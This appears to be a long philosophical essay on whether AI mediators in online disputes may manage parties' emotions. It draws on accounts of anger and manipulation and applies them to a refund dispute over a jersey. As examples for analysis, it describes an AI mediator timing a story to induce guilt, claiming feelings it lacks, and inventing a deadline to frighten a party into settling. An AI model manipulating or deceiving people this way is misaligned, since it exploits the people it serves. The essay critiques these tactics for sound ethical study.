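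An AI mediator may also give repeat players a larger advantage. A shop that brings 200 complaints to the same system could learn which phrases make the system step in and which make it ask the customer to be understanding. A customer who uses the system once would not learn this. The shop would find it harder to learn the same about human mediators, because they vary more from day to day and it would not always get the same one. However, an operator can publish an AI system's instructions, which nobody can do with a human mediator's instincts.

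The chat also leaves a record. Coben and Love tell mediators to be sceptical of any covert move that would lead a party to see them as a trickster in hindsight. With a human mediator, this test is mostly hypothetical, because private sessions rarely leave a transcript and, as Waldman observes, confidentiality discourages discussion of what mediators do in them. With an AI mediator, an auditor whom both parties trust could read both chats and check for such moves.

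### Is every helpful move partly hidden?

One objection to allowing only open influence is that no mediator is fully open. Parties can see that a mediator has put out cookies without knowing why. Coben and Love approve of comfortable furniture and good lighting because everyone can see them, but admit that most people probably wouldn't notice them. If lighting that people don't notice is acceptable, it isn't obvious why a smell they don't notice would be unacceptable.

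The best reply is that leaving something unsaid differs from needing to conceal it. Parties wouldn't mind if a mediator explained the lighting afterwards, but they would complain if the mediator explained the hidden messages in the slide show. On this reading, a mediator doesn't have to explain every choice but must be able to explain any of them without losing the parties' trust. The injected smell is a borderline case, and Coben and Love say only that it is closer to unacceptable.

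Coben and Love also argue that openness need not make a mediator's technique less effective. When people reject a good proposal because their opponent made it, some mediators present it as their own idea. Coben and Love suggest instead asking the party whether they would value the proposal differently if it had come from the mediator. The question helps the party notice the bias and correct for it.

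This is hard to reconcile with Coben and Love's worry about repeat players, who seem to be immune because they recognise what the mediator is doing. If so, explaining a tactic to a novice should weaken it too. Coben and Love do not address this, but their examples suggest that the effect depends on the tactic. Shaw's remark about the mortgage would work on someone who knew why she made it, because the money would pay off the debt. A long silence works by making people uncomfortable, and probably works less well on someone who expects it. Openness would then mostly weaken the tactics that give a party no reason to change their mind, which supporters of open influence can most easily give up. Experiments could test whether disclosure has this effect, but Coben and Love cite none.

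Another difficulty is that people's reactions to learning they were influenced depend on the outcome. A seller who is happy with the deal will forgive a lot of deliberate influence, but one who regrets it may resent even a small gesture, such as an offer of coffee. A mediator who imagines only grateful parties will therefore approve of almost any tactic. It would be safer to imagine explaining the tactic to whichever party did worse.

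### Who decides what helps?

A more serious weakness of the self-determination question is that the mediator usually answers it. Mediators who want a settlement will tend to believe that calming the seller helps the seller decide. Coben complains in an earlier column that mediators excuse their manipulation as a way of fostering self-determination, which does not make it any less manipulative. In *Trick or Treat*, Coben and Love accept that a mediator who aims only at settlement will use different moves from one who aims at understanding. Two honest mediators could therefore give different answers about the same move.

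A mediator can steer a party using only true statements. Shaw reminded the plaintiff of his mortgage when the talks were failing. She could have reminded him instead that he might win more in court, which would also have helped him understand his options. Under the bar association's opinion, a lawyer-mediator may give truthful information that makes it obvious whether a party should accept, as long as the mediator does not say so outright. Waldman doubts that this leaves much of a distinction between information and advice.

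Defenders of the open-influence view can reply that the self-determination question is more specific than "is this good for them?". A mediator can ask the seller what the buyer wants, what the options are and what happens if the talks fail. The break helped, in Coben and Love's sense, if the seller was too angry to answer before it and can answer afterwards, but not if the seller is calmer and still can't answer.

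Mediators can also check whether they calm parties only when doing so makes a settlement more likely. A mediator who calms an angry seller about to walk out should be just as ready to steady a frightened buyer about to accept too little, even if the buyer then rejects the deal. Before releasing an AI mediator, an operator could run it through many simulated disputes and count how often it slows down a party who is about to say yes. If it never does, it is probably influencing emotions to raise the settlement rate.

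The integrity question also provides some protection, because the answer depends on what the parties would think, not on what the mediator intended. Asking them is better than guessing. For example, the mediator can ask the buyer, "Would it help to look at how the seller might have seen this?" The buyer can then decide whether reappraisal is useful, and the mediator should not pursue it if the buyer says no.

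If only open influence is allowed, a seller who tells the AI mediator to stop soothing them and just pass on the offers may stay furious and walk out with nothing, when a little unannounced warmth might have led to a deal. A mediator who manages emotions would call that a needless loss. On the open-influence view, the mediator can warn the seller what they would lose by walking out and offer a break, but then has to let them go.

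## The case for leaving emotions alone

On the open-influence view, the seller in the jersey dispute can tell the mediator to stop soothing them. Supporters of the hands-off view think the mediator should not have tried to soothe the seller at all, for two independent reasons.

One objection to changing the parties' emotions applies to any mediator. Anger can be a correct response to a wrong, so a mediator who calms an angry party may also remove a valid complaint. The other objection applies only to machines. An AI mediator may feel nothing when it displays sympathy, it may misread the people it is trying to help, and no professional body can discipline it. A judge persuaded only by the second objection could let human mediators calm people but refuse to let software do it. A follower of Bush and Folger would object in both cases.

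### When anger is correct

In 1965 the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley debated at the Cambridge Union whether the American dream had come at the expense of Black Americans. Buckley did not deny the wrongs that Baldwin described, but he argued that dwelling on them would not help Black people and that white people would respond to Black anger with violence. *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018) calls this the counterproductivity critique, which holds that people should give up their anger because it makes things worse for them. The case for managing emotions in mediation has the same form, since it rests on angry people losing deals.

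Srinivasan grants, for the sake of argument, that anger generally makes things worse, but it can still be apt, meaning that it fits what happened. Someone disappointed by a friend's betrayal wishes the friend had acted differently, while someone angry about it thinks the friend ought to have. Anger is therefore apt only if someone did wrong. The angry person must also know about the wrong, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it. Someone who stays furious for life after finding out that a friend lied about liking a meal is angry out of proportion to the wrong.

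To show why consequences don't settle the matter, Srinivasan imagines an unfaithful lover who says that getting angry will only lead to more cheating. The prediction may be accurate, but it changes the subject from what the lover did to the effects of the anger, which gives the betrayed person another reason to be angry. A mediator who tells the seller "getting angry won't get you a deal" changes the subject in the same way. The remark is less insulting than the lover's because the mediator hasn't wronged the seller, but it can still suggest that the accusation in the buyer's review is only a practical problem.

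Srinivasan thinks apt anger has value even when it does no good, because it is a way of appreciating how bad something is, much as people appreciate beauty by responding to it and not only by knowing it is there. Someone who did everything morality requires but felt nothing about injustice would be missing something. By expressing anger, people also mark a wrong publicly and ask others to see it as one. Srinivasan accepts that giving up apt anger may sometimes be best overall, but calls this a sacrifice and thinks anyone who recommends it must explain why the practical gain is worth more.

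As a compromise, mediators might let the parties feel as angry as they like but require them to keep their language civil. Srinivasan doubts that everyone can do this, because for many people a raised voice is part of being angry, and they could separate the two only after long retraining. This is less of a problem in a text chat, where the seller can swear at the screen and then type something polite. In *Anger, Affective Injustice and Emotion Regulation*, the philosophers Archer and Mills, who otherwise share Srinivasan's position, see no harm in counting to ten before speaking, because this controls what a person communicates and leaves the anger alone. By the same reasoning, a mediator could suggest a short break to let the seller choose their words.

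### Who has to calm down

Trina Grillo, a law professor and mediator, made a related complaint about mediation itself in *The Mediation Alternative* (1991). California and some other states had begun to require divorcing parents to mediate custody disputes. Grillo argued that mediators steered these parents away from blame and the past and towards compromise and the future, and treated anger as something to vent briefly and then put aside.

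Grillo thought that discouraging anger in mediation was especially hard on women, because many had learned from childhood that anger was unbecoming in them. A wife who had only just begun to feel angry about her marriage might need that anger to insist on anything, but a mediator with the court's backing told her it was getting in the way. In some California counties the mediator could also make a recommendation to the judge, so a mother who stayed angry risked looking like the difficult parent.

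Tokarz writes in *Grillo's rigorous path to intentional, mindful mediation* that Grillo's article was influential while American courts were expanding mediation. Supporters at the time promoted mediation as an informal, noncoercive forum where people could be heard. One reply to Grillo was that courts should correct the faults of compulsory mediation and keep it where it worked. Practice may also have changed, since most mediators in Douglas and Coburn's later survey encouraged people to express emotion freely. But a mediator who gives the wife five minutes to be angry before turning to the weekend schedule is still doing what Grillo objected to.

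Srinivasan uses the term "affective injustice" for the injustice of having to choose between being aptly angry about one's situation and improving it. People who face this choice did nothing to bring it about, and they are most often people whose anger others already dismiss. When others hear a woman's anger as shrillness, or a Black man's as a threat, expressing it harms them more than the same anger would harm someone else. A mediator who asks both parties equally for a calmer tone may therefore be asking much more of one of them.

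The danger is clearest in family disputes. Mills (2019) argues in *Family Abuse and the Pressure to Forgive* that pressure to forgive can harm victims of abuse. The people who apply this pressure often confuse forgiveness with reconciliation and want to avoid the discomfort of blame or estrangement. A mediator who encourages warmth between former spouses, without knowing that one abused the other, adds to the pressure. An AI mediator with a fixed instruction to reduce hostility would add to it in every such case it handled.

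The jersey seller is not oppressed, and it would be a stretch to say that the seller suffers affective injustice when a mediator calls a break. The argument from aptness still applies to the seller, because a small wrong can justify a little anger. The argument from injustice is stronger in custody and workplace cases, where one party has often had less power for years, and these are also the cases that courts most want AI to help with.

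### Following instead of directing

Bush and Folger also favor leaving emotions alone, but for a different reason. Their approach, transformative mediation, treats strong feeling as part of what a party has to say, so their argument does not depend on whether the party's anger is apt.

A transformative mediator reflects what a party has expressed without softening it. If the seller writes that the buyer is a liar who tried to ruin the shop, a mediator who is managing emotions might say, "You were upset by the review." A transformative mediator would say something closer to "You're furious. You think this customer lied about you in public, and you want people to know it." The seller can correct this, add to it or decide that it sounds excessive. The mediator might then ask whether the seller wants to say more about the review or move on to the refund, and do whichever the seller chooses.

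Hearing one's own words repeated can change how one feels, so the transformative mediator influences emotion, as every mediator does, but without trying to move it in a particular direction. If the seller becomes angrier after hearing the reflection, perhaps because they realise how much the accusation hurt, the mediator hasn't failed. A mediator who was trying to calm the parties would have to treat the same anger as a mistake to correct.

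This rules out the way Hale and Gratch's system works, since it steps in over personal attacks, among other things. A hands-off AI mediator would reflect messages when a party wanted that, and otherwise pass them on. It could still end a chat over a threat of violence, which it can do without trying to change how anyone feels. Srinivasan similarly treats violence separately from anger, because violence, where it is wrong, is presumably wrong in itself, whatever harm anger does.

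But if a mediator lets the parties follow their anger, they can reach an impasse. Bush and Folger expect that parties will usually reach an agreement anyway, but strangers arguing over $75 have little reason to stay in the chat long enough to settle.

### Keeping the claim and dropping the hostility

Defenders of managing emotions can reply that reappraisal could remove an angry party's wish to hurt the other side and leave the complaint as it was, so a mediator does not have to choose between a party who is angry and one who gives in. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes such a state, which she calls "Transition-Anger". According to *Calm down, you'll make it worse* (Roux, 2025), she thinks ordinary anger has no value but makes an exception for Transition-Anger, which is closer to compassionate hope and aims at putting things right. She advises angry people to move to it as quickly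 as they can.

Nussbaum's low opinion of ordinary anger depends on the claim that it involves a desire for payback. Srinivasan disagrees, because a person whose friend has betrayed them may want the friend to recognise the pain the betrayal caused, which is different from wanting the friend to come to harm. If she is right, plenty of ordinary anger lacks the hostility that the mediator wants to remove. The seller who demands a public correction may be angry in this way, in which case a mediator who hears only aggression will try to remove hostility that the seller doesn't feel.

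Archer and Mills examine the reappraisal reply in more detail, citing psychological research which finds that reappraisal reduces anger and is associated with better wellbeing, whereas hiding an emotion does not make the bad feeling go away. Hiding emotions also seems to impair memory. In a 1999 experiment by Richards and Gross, people looked at slides of injured men and read facts about them. Those who had to hide their feelings remembered less than those who reappraised what they saw. A party who spends a mediation trying to look calm might therefore miss some of what the other side is offering.

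So Archer and Mills accept that reappraisal works better than hiding anger. Their worry is about what happens to the complaint, and this depends on the kind of reappraisal:

- A person can decide that the act was not wrong after all. If it was wrong, this gives up the complaint.
- They can take a broader view, such as that they are lucky in most respects. The complaint survives, but this comes close to ignoring it. The broader view can also backfire, as when a woman who thinks about one incident of harassment remembers all the others.
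- They can look at the event as an outsider would. They still believe that someone wronged them, but Archer and Mills think the complaint loses force, because "You wronged me" is a stronger thing to say than "you have done wrong".

Archer and Mills write about victims of oppression who manage their own anger, and they don't claim that reappraisal is always a mistake even for those victims. The loss of force also matters less in mediation than in a protest, because the seller isn't trying to rouse anyone and the buyer may find it easier to apologise after a measured complaint than a furious one.

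In the jersey dispute, a reappraisal can preserve the buyer's claim to a refund but not the accusation of fraud. A buyer who accepts that the seller only worded the page badly can still want $75 back, because a badly worded page is reason enough for a refund. But fraud requires intent, so the buyer would have to drop that accusation. If the seller did change the page to trick customers, the mediator has talked the buyer out of a true belief.

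### Two angry sellers

Imagine first a seller whose listing plainly said that the jersey was not for any particular player. The buyer missed this and, two weeks later, publicly called the seller a liar and a crook. That wronged the seller, even if the buyer believed it, so the seller's anger about it is apt. The seller's suspicion of extortion is not apt, because it is false in this version, and the seller's own insulting review may be out of proportion.

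If an AI mediator soothed this seller until the accusation no longer mattered to them, the parties could easily settle on a partial refund and the removal of both reviews, with no apology from the buyer. Without the apology, the seller would get about 50 points instead of 65, by the average weights in Hale and Gratch's experiment. Those points also leave out the customers who read the review and never learn that it was false. The reappraisal reply succeeds in this case because, if the mediator instead pointed out that the buyer might have misread the page, the seller could drop the suspicion of extortion and keep the demand for a correction.

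Suppose instead that the seller is mistaken about the listing. The page named Bryant when the buyer ordered, but someone else at the shop later changed it, and the seller has seen only the new version. Srinivasan would call this seller's anger excused but inapt, because the seller had grounds for it but nobody had done what the seller thought. After learning the truth, the seller should not insist that the anger was fitting, and loses no valid claim when the anger goes away.

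Soothing the seller is still a poor remedy here. The seller might agree to the same partial refund but still believe the buyer is a liar. The buyer, who has every right to be angry, would then get half of what the shop owes. Seeing an old copy of the page would change the seller's mind, and probably the terms too.

A warm tone works on both sellers, whatever the listing said, while evidence about the listing affects them differently. Since the mediator in the jersey dispute doesn't know which seller it has, it has good reason to look for a saved copy of the listing before trying to calm anyone. The case for leaving the anger alone is weaker if there is no copy to find, because both parties may then walk away with nothing over a fact that neither can prove.

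The argument from aptness therefore supports a weaker conclusion than a ban on calming people. If giving up apt anger is a sacrifice that is sometimes worth making, the angry party should decide whether to make it. A mediator who openly offers a different way of seeing things leaves that decision with them. The hands-off view needs the further premise that parties can't easily refuse what a mediator offers. This is plausible when a court has ordered the mediation, as in the cases that worried Grillo, but much less plausible when two strangers can close a chat window.

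### Sympathy that nobody feels

The objections to machines come mostly from judges, lawyers and mediators. In June 2026 India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, said at an Indian High Commission event in London that AI can assist mediation but never replace the mediator, who must apply both "mind" and "heart". *AI can assist mediation but can never replace a human mediator* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that he was willing to let AI predict how a case would end in court. He objected to using it to predict whether a mediation would succeed, because that means "allowing it to read human behaviour", which "goes against the life of mediation".

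Kant was speaking about predictions, and did not say that AI would read people badly. If reading behaviour is itself the problem, more accurate systems make it worse. The objection would also apply to any AI mediator that looks for anger in order to reduce it.

A more familiar objection is that AI lacks feeling. In *AI Mediation*, a post on a law journal's blog, Nappi says that AI completely lacks emotion, empathy and a moral compass, and defines empathy as an ability to "grasp and experience another's feelings". This definition supports two separate objections. The first is that an AI mediator fails to grasp what a party feels, which a later version may do better. The second is that it doesn't experience those feelings, which would remain true even if it grasped them perfectly.

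Srinivasan does not discuss machines, but her account of anger suggests why it matters whether a mediator feels anything, even if the seller calms down either way. If anger is a call for other people to recognise a wrong, a human mediator who is moved by the seller's story has partly given that recognition. An AI mediator that simulates sympathy by writing "I'm so sorry this happened to you" only gives the seller the impression that someone has recognised the wrong. The seller may then stop pressing the complaint although nobody has yet taken it seriously, so on this view simulated sympathy does more harm when it is more effective.

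Nappi also points out that parties can report human mediators who break the rules, and that professional bodies can sanction them. An AI mediator has no licence to lose and no reputation among colleagues. A human mediator who sees a party flinch at a careless remark will also usually feel ashamed and try to make up for it. A better model wouldn't fix the lack of accountability. Rules could partly fix it, though not the lack of feeling, by making the people who run the system answer for what it does.

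### Objections that better systems could answer

Other critics say only that AI does the job badly. In *Pouring a Little Psychological Cold Water on Online Dispute Resolution*, the law professor Jean Sternlight (2020) wrote that people would probably be better than technology at creating empathy, building trust and persuading others to rethink strongly felt beliefs. She called this an instinct, limited it to the short term, and urged researchers to test it. She also wondered whether holographic mediators might one day build better rapport than many humans. Hale and Gratch's experiment is the sort of test she asked for, and the AI mediator did better than the novices on expressed emotion. The experiment did not include experienced mediators or face-to-face meetings, so Sternlight may still be right about those.

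Joseph Panetta, an executive at the online dispute resolution company Immediation, went further in an article for Bloomberg Law, claiming that AI can't find the creative solutions that address what a dispute is really about. In one of his examples, a politician sued a media company for slander. The mediator noticed that he kept mentioning his family and fine dining, and the company settled by paying for the whole family to eat at a Michelin-starred restaurant. Panetta describes AI as "built on black-and-white scenarios and past outcomes". That fits older software better than current language models, and a system reading a transcript could also notice what the politician kept mentioning. Panetta's company works with human mediators, so he has an interest in the answer.

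The Family Mediation Council, which sets standards for family mediators in England and Wales, is more cautious. Its *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) allows mediators to use AI tools if their clients consent, but says that mediators must always use their own judgement and should check what a tool produces. It also asks them to consider whether a tool could make them look partial, and warns that incorrect use could worsen a conflict. Later that year, in a notice headed "Talk to real experts, not AI bots", the Council said that a growing number of separating couples were asking chatbots about parenting, money and property when they needed "the judgement of a trained, accountable professional".

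Neither document discusses whether a machine can feel sympathy. The notice is about chatbots that advise one person, not mediators, and the body that published it represents people who compete with those chatbots. The distinction between advisers and mediators also applies to a report covered in November in *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"* (Hilborne, 2026). The report warned that litigants' use of AI tools could undermine attempts to de-escalate family conflict. A tool that helps a father write a fiercer statement may well do that, but a system that works for both parents has different instructions.

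Supporters of AI mediation cite the spread of chatbots as an argument for it. National Magazine's *The case for court-hosted AI family mediation in Canada* says that people without lawyers already rely on consumer chatbots with no safeguards. The proposed system would draw only on a verified collection of statutes, guidelines and decisions, cite a source for every claim, and show both spouses the same calculation. These safeguards are a reasonable answer to worries about invented law. They don't address simulated sympathy, but a system that calculates child support has little need to express sympathy.

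### Help without a show of feeling

An AI mediator can avoid faking sympathy by never claiming to feel anything, and its text may still help an angry person. A leaflet on divorce, for example, can comfort a reader who knows that it has no feelings.

A second reply is that human mediators also express sympathy they don't feel. A mediator hearing the fourth custody dispute of the week may say "that must have been very hard" out of habit. Parties accept this, and it often helps. Critics who reject an AI mediator for doing the same seem to hold it to a higher standard.

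The comparison with human mediators has limits. Coben and Love criticise human mediators for faking empathy to win a concession, so human practice isn't an agreed standard for machines to meet. A tired mediator can also still be moved if the fifth case is worse than the others, and a party who hears practised sympathy from a person knows this could happen. Experiments can test whether parties value sympathy less when they know an AI wrote it.

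The remaining objection is that a party may want someone to agree that they were wronged. An AI mediator that avoids false sympathy can't do this for the seller. It can say "Many people would be hurt by that review," but that only describes other people. Bush and Folger would not see this as a loss, because they hope for recognition from the other party. Here that is the buyer, who called the seller a crook and can take it back.

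## What makes emotional influence manipulative

Nobody in this debate defends manipulating the parties. A mediator who manages emotions would say calming the seller isn't manipulation, while a hands-off mediator may suspect it often is. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that wrongs a person because of how it works on them. Philosophers disagree about which ways of influencing people do this.

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) begins with ten tactics that a man called Irving might use on a woman called Tonya after his arguments have failed. About half work on her feelings, such as charming her, making her feel guilty or heightening one of her fears. Noggle thinks people could reasonably call all ten manipulation, but the details can change that. If Tonya is planning something seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about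 it may not be manipulative.

### Five ways to move the seller

An AI mediator in the jersey dispute could try any of these:

- Naming the anger. "You are both angry. What would each of you need to settle this?"
- Telling the seller about the nephew. With the buyer's permission, the mediator writes, "The buyer says the jersey was for a nephew who is terminally ill."
- Using the nephew to cause guilt. The mediator writes the same sentence, but holds it back until just before it passes on the buyer's demand for a full refund, because a guilty seller is more likely to agree.
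- Claiming sorrow. "I feel terrible about what you have been through."
- Inventing a deadline. "This chat closes in five minutes, and then both reviews become permanent." Hale and colleagues wrote no such rule into either party's instructions, and the mediator makes it up to frighten the seller into settling.

Most people would accept naming the anger and condemn the false deadline. The other three are harder to judge.

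### Feelings as a way around reason

A common complaint about emotional influence is that it bypasses a person's reason. The standard example is subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes someone want a drink. Noggle says that subliminal advertising is almost certainly much less effective than people imagine, but that it would clearly be manipulation if it worked as they imagine.

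This is difficult to turn into a definition. If manipulation has to bypass reasoning completely, none of Irving's ten tactics qualifies, and neither do the mediator's five. Even the seller who believes the lie about the deadline draws a reasonable conclusion from it, that it is better to settle before the reviews become permanent.

A looser definition, covering any influence that works by something other than reasons, would be too broad. It would count graphic pictures of smoking's effects on the body as manipulation, along with many appeals to the Golden Rule, which ask people to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do. Mediators make the same appeal when they ask the seller to imagine opening the parcel. Dressing up for a job interview would also count, since a good suit is little evidence of how a person will work.

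*A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2025) raises another difficulty, based on dark patterns, software designs that deceive or manipulate users. If most people decide mainly by intuition, desire and feeling, as some research suggests, then interference with their rationality is a poor test of manipulation, because they weren't relying mainly on reason to begin with.

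Fitting emotions are a bigger problem for the bypassing view. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk 2024) gives the example of a passenger who shouts to warn a driver about an accident. The shout frightens the driver and contains hardly any argument, but nobody would call it manipulation. The fear is the right response to what is on the road, and it makes the driver brake. Sympathy for a dying child is also a right response. Defenders of the bypassing view could reply that fitting emotions belong to reason. They would then have to say which emotional appeals are fitting, and Noggle points out that this is close to the question they were trying to answer.

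### Feelings that do not fit

Noggle's 1996 account defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it is inappropriate to the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. In Shakespeare's play, Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational jealousy.

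On Noggle's definition, whether influence is manipulative depends on the manipulator's own standard. Lying is similar, because a liar says what they believe to be false, even if it happens to be true. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* credits the definition with potentially showing this parallel and with avoiding long-running disputes about autonomy, freedom and practical rationality.

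Each emotion fits different facts. Srinivasan's condition for anger was that someone did wrong. Guilt fits a person who has done wrong, sympathy fits another person's suffering, and fear fits a danger. The nephew's illness makes sympathy for the buyer fitting, whoever is right about the listing. It doesn't make guilt fitting, because the seller didn't cause the illness. Guilt about the sale fits only if the page named Bryant. Sympathy might still be a good reason for a generous refund, but it isn't evidence of what the page said.

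A person can also feel too little. Suppose a mediator thinks the buyer has slandered the seller, and soothes the seller until it no longer bothers them. The seller now feels less anger than the mediator thinks the facts justify. On Noggle's account this is manipulation, even though the mediator didn't lie and everyone feels better. An AI mediator whose job is to calm people down could manipulate them in this way.

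Other philosophers think the target's beliefs and feelings must actually be faulty, not just faulty in the manipulator's opinion. If a mediator sincerely but wrongly believes that the seller cheated and tries to make the seller feel guilty, Noggle would call it an honest mistake, while a philosopher who uses this objective standard would call it manipulation.

Neither version explains pressure very well. A mediator might ask the seller eleven times, "Are you sure you can't offer something?", until the seller gives in. The seller hasn't acquired a false belief or an unfitting emotion, but the mediator has worn them down. In 2020 Noggle revised the account, mainly to cover such cases, and in 2025 he defended the new version in a book. He now defines manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. He argues that people who give in to manipulative pressure do make a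 mistake, because they act against their own better judgement.

The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts this. (He and Noggle comment on each other's accounts in a special issue listed in the Journal of Practical Ethics' *new content alert*.) Cohen thinks no definition can capture every case, and that manipulation isn't typically bad. He counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly. In this sense, mediators manipulate people all the time and are usually right to. But we would still need to know which kinds of manipulation are wrong.

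### Hidden and careless influence

In 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether this would change the emotions they displayed. Some saw fewer posts with positive words and others saw fewer with negative words. Sunstein opens *Manipulation* with this experiment. It required no false posts, but users could hardly have noticed which posts were missing.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. As Noggle explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they call an influence hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Facebook's experiment was hidden, but it fits the rest of the definition less well, because the company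 was trying to change moods rather than any particular decision.

The argument for this view is that people who know about an influence can take it into account. A seller who knows the mediator is trying to make them feel guilty can ask whether they have anything to feel guilty about. Susser and his co-authors think hidden influence takes this opportunity away, and they regard the loss of autonomy as a deeper harm than any loss of money.

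It isn't obvious what has to stay hidden for influence to be manipulative. Klenk lists the intended result, the psychological mechanism and the way the message was produced as possibilities. The seller in the jersey dispute probably knows that the mediator wants a settlement, but may not realise that it timed a message to cause guilt, or that a machine wrote the message. If hiding that a machine wrote it were enough, every undisclosed AI message would be manipulative, even a harmless greeting.

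Manipulation can also happen in the open. Most people recognise a guilt trip as it happens, and Ruohonen and colleagues cite surveys in which many people were fully aware that websites and algorithms were manipulating them. Those who think manipulation must be hidden reply that an open influence is either irresistible, which makes it coercion, or resistible, in which case a person who gives in has just acted on a bad reason. This is hard to accept for a guilt trip, because a seller can see exactly what the mediator is doing, give in anyway, and reasonably complain afterwards. Klenk adds a moral objection. If exposing manipulation is enough to end it, the obvious remedy is to train victims to spot it, but he thinks regulators should restrain the manipulators instead.

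Klenk's own test is indifference. An influence is manipulative if it aims at some result and the influencer didn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the person. A fraudster who texts a parent while posing as their child in distress may plan the message in detail, but doesn't care whether it gives the parent a good reason to pay. Klenk compares this to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit, speech that is indifferent to the truth.

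This test may classify too much influence as manipulative. Klenk counts it as manipulation when an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, even if the visitors know why. Coben and Love accept a mediator who warms cookies in front of the parties, although the smell gives them no information about their dispute. The job applicant in the good suit also seems manipulative by this test, but Klenk doesn't regard the applicant as a manipulator. Klenk accepts that the idea of revealing reasons needs more detail.

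### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies four accounts to the five moves. For the bypassing view it uses the looser definition, and for Noggle the 1996 account.

| What the mediator does | Bypasses reason | Causes a state it thinks unfitting | Is hidden and exploits a weakness | Is indifferent to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names both parties' anger and asks what they need | Only if the naming itself calms them | No | No | No, if it wants the answers |
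| Tells the seller about the nephew | Yes, if pity does the work | No | No | No, if it thinks the story bears on the dispute |
| Times the story to cause guilt | Yes | Yes, if it thinks the guilt undeserved | Yes, if the seller can't see the purpose | Yes |
| Claims to feel sorry | Yes | Yes, if it takes the claim to be false | Yes, if the seller believes it | Yes |
| Invents a deadline | Yes, through fear | Yes | Yes | Yes |

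The accounts nearly agree about naming the anger. Naming it can calm people without giving them a reason to be calm, which is enough to worry someone who holds the loose bypassing view. But the mediator then asks the parties for their reasons. On Klenk's account, the same words would be manipulative if the mediator used them only because they tend to produce settlements. One way to check for this is to see whether the mediator does anything with the parties' answers.

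Telling the seller about the nephew is manipulative only under the bypassing view, and this counts against that view. The story is true as far as the mediator knows, sympathy is a fitting response to it, and the seller can see what the mediator is telling them. If the mediator kept quiet, the seller wouldn't learn the fact that best explains why the buyer is so upset about a $75 jersey.

The accounts disagree most about timing the story to cause guilt, although the words are the same. Noggle's verdict depends on whether the mediator thinks the seller deserves to feel guilty. In the jersey dispute, the mediator doesn't know, and it may not care. If it only wants the guilt to be useful, whether or not it is deserved, Noggle's test for emotions doesn't clearly apply. His standard for attention might, because the seller is thinking about a dying child when they should be thinking about the listing.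 Klenk's account clearly applies if the mediator doesn't care, because that is what he objects to. On the hidden-influence view, the verdict depends on whether the seller realizes why the mediator chose that moment, even though the mediator does the same thing either way.

Even if the story has to come at some point and any timing will affect the seller, that doesn't justify every choice of timing. Noggle answers a similar defence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with the example of a man on a packed subway train. The man can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

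The guilt might also lead to the right result. Suppose the page did name Bryant, so the seller owes the refund but pays it only out of guilt about the nephew. The philosopher Massimo Renzo would still call this manipulation, because his account includes interfering with a person's reasoning so that they do the right thing for the wrong reason. The seller still hasn't learned that the listing was misleading.

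Good consequences can sometimes justify manipulation. Noggle imagines an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Even then, many would say the interrogator should use an honest method if one works. The mediator has an honest method, which is to tell the seller about the nephew earlier and for its own sake.

Whether claiming sorrow is manipulative depends on what each side believes. If the seller knows that the mediator is an AI and assumes it feels nothing, "I feel terrible" works like a polite formula and hides little. A seller who thinks the mediator is a person will believe it. After the talks in Hale and Gratch's experiment, sellers read a debrief that identified who had been an AI. Klenk would object even if the seller isn't fooled, provided the mediator chose the sentence only for its soothing effect.

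The political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion in a democracy are stricter, and forbid appealing to emotions that the persuader doesn't share. An AI mediator that feels nothing could then make no emotional appeals, and couldn't even mention the nephew in the hope of sympathy. This seems too strict for mediation, since a human mediator who was unmoved by the nephew's illness could still properly tell the seller about it.

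The invented deadline is classed as manipulative in all four columns. Only the strict bypassing view would allow it, because the seller reasons correctly from a false belief, and this is a good reason to reject that view. Online shops use the same trick when they show a countdown timer for an offer that isn't ending. If the chat really were about to close, the mediator should tell the parties, and some hurry would be fitting. Hale and Gratch found that their AI mediator sent more messages about time than the human mediators did, but their coding doesn't show whether those messages were accurate.

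### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Noggle's account depends on what the influencer believes and is trying to do. When a language model writes "I feel terrible," it isn't clear that it has any belief about its own feelings or any intention to change the seller's, and the people who built the system never saw the sentence.

In the encyclopedia, Noggle sets out several possible answers to whether machines can manipulate people. Manipulation might not require intention, or it might, in which case machines don't manipulate. Some philosophers hold that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence only resembles manipulation. Klenk holds that a lack of concern for reasons is enough to make influence manipulative. Another option is to call a system manipulative when its designers didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation.

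Noggle expects many people to dislike both of the simplest answers. If machines can't manipulate, then a seller who gives in to a false deadline was manipulated if a person typed it but not if a model did, even though it affects the seller in the same way. If intention doesn't matter, it is hard to distinguish manipulation from accidents, such as a typo that turns a $20 offer into a frightening $200 demand.

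Even a person may need only a weak intention to count as manipulating someone. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them even though she doesn't consciously intend to. If this is right, a machine's lack of a conscious plan doesn't show that it isn't manipulating anyone.

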